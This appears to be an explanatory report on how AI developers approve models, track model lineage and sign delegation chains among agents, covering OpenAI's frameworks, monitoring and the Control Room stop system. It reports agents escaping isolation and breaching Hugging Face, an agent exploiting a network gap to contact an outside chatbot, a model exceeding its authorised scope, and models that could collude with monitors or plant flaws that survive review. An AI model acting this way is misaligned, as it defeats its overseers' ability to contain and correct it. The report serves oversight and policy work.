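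Some indirect evidence comes from the review of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel did, but made only 46% of the human panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers also repeated each other far more often than two humans did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 54% of participants in a trial at the AAAI-26 conference found the AI reviews useful, while 49% said the AI review missed points that a human would probably have caught.

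These results support using both kinds of reviewer. They may not apply to code, which a reviewer can run and test, and the balance between them could shift as models improve. Quite possibly, automated reviewers already find more ordinary bugs than a tired engineer with twice the usual number of pull requests to review.

Even so, finding defects is only one reason for review. Whether the treatment of unfinished runs was a defect depended on what the team wanted, and the lead believed the software did something else. An automated reviewer might have flagged that line of code, but someone who knew the ranking's purpose would still have had to judge it. The same applies to larger choices, such as whether A should write B's training data.

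Bodkin and colleagues want to keep the requirement for human understanding until a developer can make a strong *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe without it. The requirement seems right for decisions about which models to train and release, where a person is supposed to be able to refuse. It is harder to justify for every line of routine code, especially if a thorough automated check finds more faults at lower cost. Their design partly allows for this difference, since auditors can focus on important contributions and skip those that pose little risk.

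A company that relies on automated review also needs to know which model reviewed the code. If the reviewer was A itself, or a model built on the same base, it might well share the weakness that produced the flaw in A's script. The company could avoid this by recording the lineage of both author and reviewer and choosing a reviewer from a different model family.

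## Who approves a new model or an update, and on what evidence?

At the largest AI developers, the companies' own executives approve new models, mainly on evidence of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. A model's ancestry plays almost no part. OpenAI's main safety framework treats ancestry as relevant in only one footnote, as a reason to skip extra safeguards. OpenAI stopped or delayed training several times in 2026, but usually after something had gone wrong rather than because a model had reached a preset limit.

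### Five decisions that can need approval

A company can place a capability gate at five points in a model's life, and the available evidence differs from one to the next.

| Decision | In the worked example | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Fine-tuning M with A's script and dataset | Records of M, A, the script and the dataset |
| Use the model inside the company | Giving staff access to B | Tests of B |
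| Let the model work on its successor | B writes the next model's data or code | Tests of B and its record in internal use |
| Release the model | Customers run agent C on B | The same, plus any outside tests |
| Change it afterwards | Fine-tuning B again, or giving C new tools | Comparisons with the approved version |

Lineage records matter most before a training run, because the company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It can only examine the planned ingredients and perhaps train a small trial version. The decision to let a model work on its successor is the easiest to overlook, because staff who can use B for coding will probably use it on whatever they are working on, which at an AI company often includes the next model.

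OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards before the model advances to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. During internal deployment, a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before that stage, OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment and how easily it can be monitored, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions.

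None of these stages is specifically for work on a successor. That work can begin during research, where models already process data and generate training samples.

### The approval path at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The approval path has six steps:

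1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software available, to find the most it can do.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, in a Capabilities Report. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper testing.
3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well that works and what risk remains.
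4. The group recommends deployment, further testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, decides.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group has little independent power. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair and can make decisions without it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't set a level of assurance, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. That seems fair, because the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the executives who decide what is sufficient also answer for the cost of a delay.

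In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The new document sets a lower threshold for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The older threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also commits to recording why it accepts a model's remaining risk and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This record could be the most useful part of the file for later updates, since a reviewer can use it to see which changes should reopen the decision.

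### Thresholds for AI research

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect, relative to 2024, equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 seems close to this threshold, though whether it matches a mid-career engineer is debatable.

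For a model rated High in self-improvement, meaning it can do much of the work on its successor, the framework's main table lists only stronger security, chiefly to protect the model from theft. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for a model rated High in any category.

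Critical means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either of two signs. The first is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, with an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 (two earlier OpenAI models) about every four weeks. OpenAI calls this second sign a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have finished about three generations of models before the sign confirmed that the threshold had been crossed. OpenAI's rule at Critical is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

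The Frontier Governance Framework adds tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI describes as exploratory. A model in the middle tier does sustained work at roughly the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, for example by inserting subtle flaws that survive expert review. That ability is a more relevant test for a model in A's position than research speed, because A could plant such a flaw in B's training script.

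### The footnote on ancestry

A footnote in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ordinarily exempts models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from a model below the High capability threshold from additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly.

This makes sense for a quantised copy but is harder to apply to B, which descends from M by fine-tuning and from A by distillation. If M is below High and A is above it, the footnote doesn't specify which parent counts. It also covers only capability. In the experiments on subliminal learning, students picked up backdoors and cheating from teachers built on the same base model, so a child can inherit a trait that makes it unsafe even if it is no more capable than its parent.

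OpenAI takes a stricter view of distillation by outsiders. *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student can learn a teacher's advanced capabilities without inheriting its safeguards. The same could happen when OpenAI distills its own models. The footnote partly addresses this risk because its exemption doesn't cover children of a model that has already reached High.

Neither OpenAI framework requires the approver to know which models wrote a candidate's training data or code, or chose its checkpoint. Adding this information to the Capabilities Report would take little work if the company already kept the records, and it would help the testers choose what to look for.

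### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur across companies' frameworks, though the details vary a good deal. These include conditions for halting development and schedules for testing during training, before deployment and after it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to resemble OpenAI's framework. In version 2.2, from May 2025, a model reached the lower threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI scaling. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were adequate. At the lower threshold, the company had to argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level, which is more than OpenAI's main table requires at High self-improvement.

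Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies on periodic risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR criticized the staff survey in the February 2026 risk report, which suggests that these reports need better evidence on AI research to support decisions.

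OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions limit the damage, but requirements that depend on what competitors do give less protection in a race, when the pressure to lower them is strongest.

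The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review of the safety case before external launch once a model reaches a relevant critical capability level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal use. This comes closer than OpenAI's three stages to requiring approval before a model works on a successor.

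### Pauses and a shelved release in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

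OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs and evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to 28 August, ten days after the announcement. "More evidence" sets no threshold, so an outsider cannot tell from the condition alone whether OpenAI had met it.

On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The April 2025 framework, which defines the Critical threshold, calls for halting development of such a model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, though OpenAI may have written one elsewhere before it released Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported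 in August that a new version of the framework was coming and that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. No new version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

According to 日本時事新聞, the September pause was caused by an agent in a training task that exploited a faulty network setting on 20 September to send a question to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. The Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* also gives 1 October as the restart date and adds that the models no longer had internet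 access.

This is the easiest of the 2026 decisions to assess, because an evaluator can check whether a network route is closed. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a model is aligned. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI also held back a finished model on the evidence of behavioural tests. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

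But a model withheld from release can still write training data, code or tests for the next one unless a separate rule forbids it. OpenAI has since introduced GPT-6.2 Astra, and the name doesn't show whether it started from the withheld model's weights or learned from its outputs. Its approver would need to know, because if it did either, the failure that stopped the older model's release would be an obvious thing to test for.

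### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

Ideally, such documentation would amount to a full safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ties such a case to the setting in which the system will operate. An argument that B is safe to train on isolated computers may depend entirely on the isolation, and would then fail once staff connected B to the company's source code. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

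In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, software that enforces part of this idea. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. OpenAI requires every research job that uses agents to have a link to an approved safety case. When the job starts, it obtains an ID from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
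3. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room marks the ID as terminated and refuses further requests. Output ends within 35 seconds. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions.
4. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses every request.

Unlike a written policy, this check doesn't depend on researchers following it, because it runs in a central system outside their own code. The Insider adds that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system. However, the 35 seconds start only after someone or something decides to stop the job. In the September incident, most of the two and a half hours came after a person had started to investigate, and faster switches won't help much if that time was spent deciding.

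The software also checks only whether an approval exists, not whether it was justified. OpenAI described safety cases as a distant goal in September but required one for every agentic research job by November, so many of these safety cases presumably fall well short of what an aviation regulator would accept.

Control Room exists to stop jobs, but its IDs could also help track lineage. If OpenAI stored each ID with the model's exact version and the hash of any dataset the job produced, an investigator could trace the dataset back to the model that wrote it and to the safety case that allowed the job.

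### When related models test the candidate

Approval becomes circular when the evidence for a model comes from the model itself or from a closely related model. The related model might write the tests, grade the answers, monitor the training run or recommend which checkpoint to keep. The worked example is an extreme case, because the person who approved B had only A's test results as evidence.

Companies use AI monitors because people can't review everything agents do. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring at OpenAI. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should step in. A person therefore often sees a problem only if an AI system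 has flagged it.

The main danger, as with AI code reviewers, is that related models miss the same problems. Suppose, for illustration, that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the monitors come from the same base model and four-fifths of their misses coincide, about 8% get past both, so adding the second monitor only reduces missed actions from 10% to about 8%.

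Deception would make this worse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "Undermining Safeguards" as an area for research, and its examples include colluding with oversight models and planting vulnerabilities in the safeguards' code. If OpenAI finds that a model at High or Critical in any category is able or inclined to undermine safeguards, it may require safeguards that hold up against this.

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI knew what that attack looked like when it built the system. The framework suggests a harder test, in which people train an agent to be as adversarial as they like, or play that role themselves, and measure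 how much of the harmful behaviour the monitors catch.

A company could also let a model related to the candidate stop a training run but never approve one. The related model could still cause harm by failing to raise an alarm, but other monitors might raise it instead. At least one important test for approval should come from people or from a model of another family, and the candidate's parent models shouldn't have seen it. Kim and Choi did not detect transfer from judges in other model families, which gives some support for using a model from another family. But the best available monitor may belong to the candidate's own family, and using a competitor's model could expose trade secrets.

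To apply any such rule, the approver needs to know the lineage of the test writer, the grader and the monitor as well as the candidate. A company that tracked only B's parents could replace A with a reviewer that seemed independent but was a quantised copy of A under another name.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

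| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers but with published findings |

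Transluce's task directly addresses circular approval because it covers the tests as well as the scores. Apollo's access may help with tracking lineage, since it includes training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms of Apollo's work. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that tough testing doesn't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. To publish something based on conversations with employees, Apollo must establish it independently or get a formal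 statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The terms support this. Apollo receives selected models and relevant data, and an evaluator who doesn't choose what to look at may never learn that A existed.

The evaluators also don't approve anything. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so a report can influence a release only if it arrives in time. Four months is a long time at the present pace, since OpenAI published safety documents for an update to two GPT-6 models on 7 October and for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. An embedded team could work faster by checking the approval process, for example by confirming that each candidate's file lists its parents and the models that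 tested it. Comprehension audits, which pause releases when a team can't explain its work, would give outsiders more power than these agreements do.

### Limits that would apply to every company

OpenAI now argues for shared rules, partly because it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's 30 November essay proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) and other evaluations. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have to show that its models can still be monitored.

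Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and researchers can do it at any checkpoint, even before they have built a test for a particular dangerous skill. But the result depends on the chosen text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so companies would need a common method. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Reviewers can use perplexity to decide when to look closely at a model, but they still need to know its origins, because two models with the same perplexity can have quite different goals.

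In 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed a different kind of limit, a mandatory delay before a model may do AI research. Most frameworks lack a gate between using a model and letting it build its successor, and such a rule would create one.

Suppose the lag were three months from the end of training. A chain in which each model helps to make the next could then add at most four models a year, however fast the models worked. Testers would have three months to find flaws in a model before it could pass them on. Older models could do research in the meantime, so AI-assisted work wouldn't stop.

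A lag does not by itself find flaws, and it would put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors ignored it. The definition of AI research would also have to cover data filtering and test writing, or developers would reclassify that work to avoid the lag. Enforcement would depend on lineage records. An inspector would have to show that a model wrote part of a training script during its first three months, which is very hard if the version history names only the employee who ran it.

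### Approving updates

Most changes to a model are small, and a full review of each would be slow. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model covered by European rules if it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Reasons could include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses, or a serious incident. OpenAI also considers an update every six months for its most capable models. It can skip this if capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. With releases as frequent as they were in late 2026, the last exception could apply often.

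The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more structured method for medical devices that use AI. Congress gave it the power in 2022 to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, and the agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. It has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
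- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the results that a change must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

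A plan for B could work in the same way. It might allow the company to fine-tune B each month without a full review, using data from a named version of A, approved prompts and a test set that A has never seen. Changes to B's lineage, such as a new data parent, a different base model or a training script from another agent, would fall outside the plan and trigger a full review.

The plan should compare each update with the version that people approved, not with the one just before it. If every update may score one percentage point lower than its predecessor on a safety test, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without breaking the rule. If every update is compared with the approved version instead, the total loss can't exceed one point. The FDA has a similar rule for manufacturers that seek clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one that has a change plan. They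 must use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan.

The method will not transfer easily to a general-purpose model. A device that looks for tumours has a stated use and a measurable error rate. B may do thousands of tasks, and an inherited trait could appear in a task that the protocol doesn't test. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturer. If the company wrote and approved its own plan, it could make the permitted changes as broad as it liked.

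When there are few versions, a person can approve each one. In OurArk, a small system from July 2026, a person promotes every agent version. This suits agents that differ mainly in their code and written instructions, because the person can compare the old and new text. Such a comparison could have caught the inherited instruction to skip security certificate checks, but it would reveal less about a change in the weights. The person also needs time to look. Somebody who had to promote dozens of versions a day would probably start approving them without comment, as busy reviewers did at the company He and colleagues studied.

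## Does the record survive when agents delegate to other agents and tools?

Signed records can trace a permission through a chain of agents fairly well, but the link is easily lost when one of those agents uses a tool to make a new model. The records show who allowed the agent to start a training job, but they don't connect that permission to the resulting weights, and they often omit which model the agent was running on. In the worked example, agent C runs on model B. If C starts a fine-tuning job that produces a new model, D, anyone who later finds a flaw in B needs to know that B was involved in making D.

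### How agents record a hand-over

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and pass tasks to one another through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Both set the format of messages but offer weak evidence of who sent them. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 security scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. MCP has since added an optional login system, but it covers only the connection between an agent and a tool and does not record earlier agents in the delegation chain.

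*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents use the same key, a log of key use can't show which of them acted.

The usual remedy is to give each agent its own secret key. In Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), a long-lived agent publishes the matching public key at a web address its company controls, and a short-lived helper can use its public key as its name. When one agent hands a task to another, it adds a signed block to a *token*, a small file that travels with the task. The block names both agents and states the permissions and purpose. Anyone who receives the token can check the signatures and trace the delegation back to the person or system that started it.

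Each hand-over can keep or narrow the permissions but never widen them. Suppose an engineer asks a coordinating agent to improve the company's support assistant. That agent passes the training work to C, and C passes the search for suitable examples to a helper.

| Signed by | Given to | Permissions | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Coordinating agent | S₀ = {read data, write code, submit training jobs, send email} | $500 |
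| Coordinating agent | C | S₁ = {read data, submit training jobs} | $200 |
| C | Helper | S₂ = {read data} | $20 |

A tool that receives the helper's token checks that

S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

It would reject a token in which C gave the helper {read data, write code}. C can't pass on the permission to write code because C doesn't hold it, even though the engineer's original grant includes it. The engineer can also cap the number of hand-overs (AIP's default cap is three).

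*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a similar chain as an extension to OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard. It applies the same subset rule and also requires that the recipient at each step be the delegator at the next, and that the dates be in chronological order.

The subset rule limits each token but not their total. C could give each of fifty helpers a $20 token, and every token would pass, although together they would allow $1,000, five times C's own limit. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe Bounded Agents, a research system that tracks a session's history and budget. Training has the same problem, because a permission to submit jobs doesn't by itself limit how many models C can make.

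### Three ways to sign a chain of agents

In AIP, the agents sign for themselves. When the work ends, the last agent can add an optional completion block with a hash of the result and the cost. Unless the delegator or an outsider countersigns the block, it is only the agent's own account of its work.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the agent's identity. The agent's identity card has separately signed entries for its developer, code package, operator and deployment setting, so an attacker who took over the operator's servers couldn't pass the agent off as another developer's. The card also limits what the agent may ever do, so a later mistake in the company's policies can't give it permissions beyond that limit. As the agent works, it signs a log of its actions with a key that the core of the operating system protects.

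*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, August 2026) describes a scheme in which the service hosting an agent, not the agent itself, holds the key and signs a hash of each output it releases. When a task passes between separately run services, both sign the same description of the hand-over.

Liu and Yu ask for both signatures because, if only the receiving service signed, a thief with its key could falsely claim that any other service had delegated the task. AIP seems to prevent this forgery too, since the delegating agent signs each hand-over, but the recipient doesn't sign to show that it accepted the task.

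| Scheme | Who signs what | Measured cost | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | Each delegating agent signs the hand-over; the last agent may sign a hash of its result | 340–380 bytes per hand-over; 2.35 ms per task, or 0.086% of the total time | 600 attempted attacks, all rejected; ten tasks with a commercial language model |
| InterSAGE | Separate signatures for the four parts of the identity card; the agent's key signs its action log | Left to later papers | Left to later papers |
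| Liu and Yu | The hosting service signs each output's hash; both services sign a hand-over between them | 2,096 bytes of evidence; 42 ms per task, or 5.5% more time | 27,000 falsified chains, all rejected; 1,000 valid chains across three Amazon data-centre zones, all accepted |

The large test counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. AIP's 600 attempts are six attacks repeated 100 times each, and a fixed rule that rejects an attack once will normally reject it every time. The falsified chains come from 27 combinations of design, attack and test mode. Liu and Yu describe the result as a check on their software, not a measure of security.

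The 42 ms figure is also noisy. In the same test, a simpler scheme with only the child's signature took 13 ms longer than the co-signed one, probably because the language model's response time varied. Either scheme's delay is trivial compared with the time a training run takes, so it is a poor reason not to keep these records.

Co-signing adds little when one company runs everything. If the company operates the coordinating agent, C and the training service under one key, Liu and Yu's scheme requires only its signature. The company could rewrite its part of the chain and re-sign it, and all three designs that Liu and Yu compare would accept the new version. Recording the chain in an append-only log would expose the change, as it would for signed model records.

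### Recording what agents did

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes delegation graphs, which show who passed authority to whom, from provenance graphs, which show where information came from and where it went. People often confuse the two. Lineage concerns provenance, but tokens mostly record delegation.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV, a web provenance standard that describes data, processes and the people or software responsible for them. It adds categories for AI agents, tool runs, prompts, model calls and responses. A programmer adds one line to a tool's code, and the software then records the tool's inputs and outputs each time it runs. A wrapper around the language model records every prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings.

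Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Before each layer, a physics simulation predicts the results of several control settings and scores them. An agent that calls GPT-4o then chooses a setting, and its choice is included in the information used for the next layer. A mistake at layer 2 can therefore affect every layer above it, much as a flaw in one model can pass to its successors.

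With everything in one graph, an engineer can trace a bad decision back through the prompt, the scores and the simulation to the sensor readings, and forward to everything it influenced. A delegation token would show only that the agent had permission to make the decision.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the searches on an imitation of the planned workflow because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They did not measure how much the recording slows the work or how often it misses something. They describe no signatures on the graph, so its reliability depends on whoever runs the database. The graph also covers only the tools that programmers have marked.

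### How model D loses its link to agent C

Suppose the coordinating agent has given C its token. C sends the training service a request with a base model, a dataset, some settings and the token. The service checks the token and returns a job number. Hours later it saves the weights of D, and an employee deploys D as the basis of a new agent.

| Link | Record that could hold it | How the link gets lost |
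|---|---|---|
| Engineer to C | Delegation token | C uses a shared key instead |
| C to the training job | The service's request log | The service checks the token but stores only the company's account name |
| Training job to D | The service's job record | Nobody stores D's hash with the job number |
| D to the new agent | The new agent's identity record | The record contains a key but no model |
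| B to C | C's identity record | The record contains a key but no model |

The link from the job to D is hard to keep because the request finishes long before the training does. C receives a job number, and if C signs a completion block at that point, the hash in it may cover only that number. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour, so the token may expire before D exists. Zhou and Zhang raise the general problem that a delayed operation can continue after its approval is no longer valid.

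PROV-AGENT has a similar difficulty. It would record C's request and the job number that came back, but the training happens later, in software that may not be marked. Even if it is marked, D would enter the graph as a data file that a task produced. When an agent later ran on D, the graph would record D again, this time as a model with a name and a provider. The published design doesn't require a link between the two entries. Souza and colleagues mention PROV-ML, a related format for model training, and combining it with PROV-AGENT might fill this gap.

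The link from B to C is easy to overlook because the chain looks complete without it. A perfect AIP chain would name the engineer, the coordinating agent and C. But AIP's identity document lists keys, delegation limits, protocols and an expiry date, not the model. InterSAGE's card covers the code package, but if C calls B over the internet, the company could replace B without changing the package. OIDC-A requires the name of the agent's model, but it only recommends the version and makes the delegation chain optional. Its example model names, such as "gpt-4", don't identify a particular set of weights.

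The subset rule also doesn't carry over from an agent to a model it makes. C may not write code or send email. D is a file and holds no permissions, so the new agent gets its permissions from the employee who deploys it. The employee could grant all four permissions in S₀, and every check would pass. That might be reasonable, but the employee should know that an agent without permission to write code trained the model that will now write it. If C passed an unwanted trait to D, C would gain influence over work that the company had chosen not to give it.

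Revocation also works differently for authority and inheritance. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of permission remains valid. That is sensible for authority, which needs only one good permission, but with inheritance one bad parent justifies new tests even if the others are sound. Cancelling C's token also leaves D working as before.

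### Eight generations and a script

*The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) contains a real case in which it is hard to say who made a model. The researchers asked coding agents to build models that interpret images of the Earth's surface, for example to map land cover or find damaged buildings. People supplied the data, software, pretrained models, four graphics processors, a 12-hour limit and a sealed scoring program that tested each submitted model on images the agent couldn't see.

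In one run, GPT-6 Astra had to map land cover from six labelled images, with 4,194 unlabelled ones to use as it liked. It worked as follows:

1. It trained models on the six labelled images and submitted them for scoring.
2. It used the best one to label the other 4,194 images.
3. It trained a new model on these labels and the six originals.
4. It repeated the process for eight generations. Each time, the best system so far supplied the labels, and the new model continued from the previous generation's weights.
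5. It wrote scripts that read the scores, promoted the best system to be the next teacher and started another generation whenever the teacher had improved.

The scripts launched, trained and checked the last generation without further action by the agent. Over the eight generations, the score rose from 56.7 to 61.9 on a scale where 100 means the predicted map matches the true one exactly. The final system, a combination of three networks, scored 60.0 on a separate hidden test.

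The labels for different kinds of parent help to answer who made the last generation.

| Contribution | Source | Kind of parent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The previous generation and, further back, a pretrained image model | Weight |
| Labels for 4,194 images | The best-scoring system so far | Data |
| Training code and control scripts | GPT-6 Astra | Code |
| Choice of teacher | A script that followed GPT-6 Astra's rule | No model made the choice at the time |
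| Six labelled images, scoring program and time limit | People | None |

GPT-6 Astra is best described as the model's maker, although it took no part while the model was training. It wrote the training code and decided in advance how a short script would choose the teacher. Because the script compared the scores, this choice doesn't fit neatly under "selection parent", but it makes sense to count GPT-6 Astra as the selection parent for lineage. Otherwise, an agent could stay out of the record of any choice by writing a rule for it beforehand.

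The people who set the task authorised the work but did not approve each generation. They allowed the agent to label images itself but did not tell it to, and GPT-6 Astra decided how many generations the lineage would have. In a run on building damage, it went through ten. An engineer who gave C permission to train "a model" might not expect ten generations of models.

A delegation chain would miss the last step of this case, because there is no hand-over for anyone to sign. The script is not an agent, so it has no identity or token of its own, and it runs with the access that GPT-6 Astra already had.

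The run's logs preserve much more, including every command, message and request for a score, so an investigator could see GPT-6 Astra write the scripts and follow the scores afterwards. But only the folder with the final submission survives when a run ends. Unless the final system needs them, the weights of earlier generations disappear, and nobody can test generation three, for example, for a flaw.

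Such a test could be useful, because weaknesses persist along these lineages. Two other agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, attempted the same task. Their first complete models scored 68.2 and 46.4 at recognising water. In the final hidden test, their finished systems were 1.3 points apart overall but 17.7 points apart on water. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lasting gap to the agents' first models, but each agent ran the task only once, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

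Zhao and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement, but the improving models were small image systems that could not have taken over GPT-6 Astra's job, and GPT-6 Astra itself did not change. The tracing problem would be more serious with models that write code, because each generation could rewrite the scripts that made it. Many such lineages would be affordable, since the GPT-6 Astra runs behind the main results each cost $100 to $170 in model usage and used at most 48 hours of processor time.

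### Tracing the agents in the Hugging Face incident

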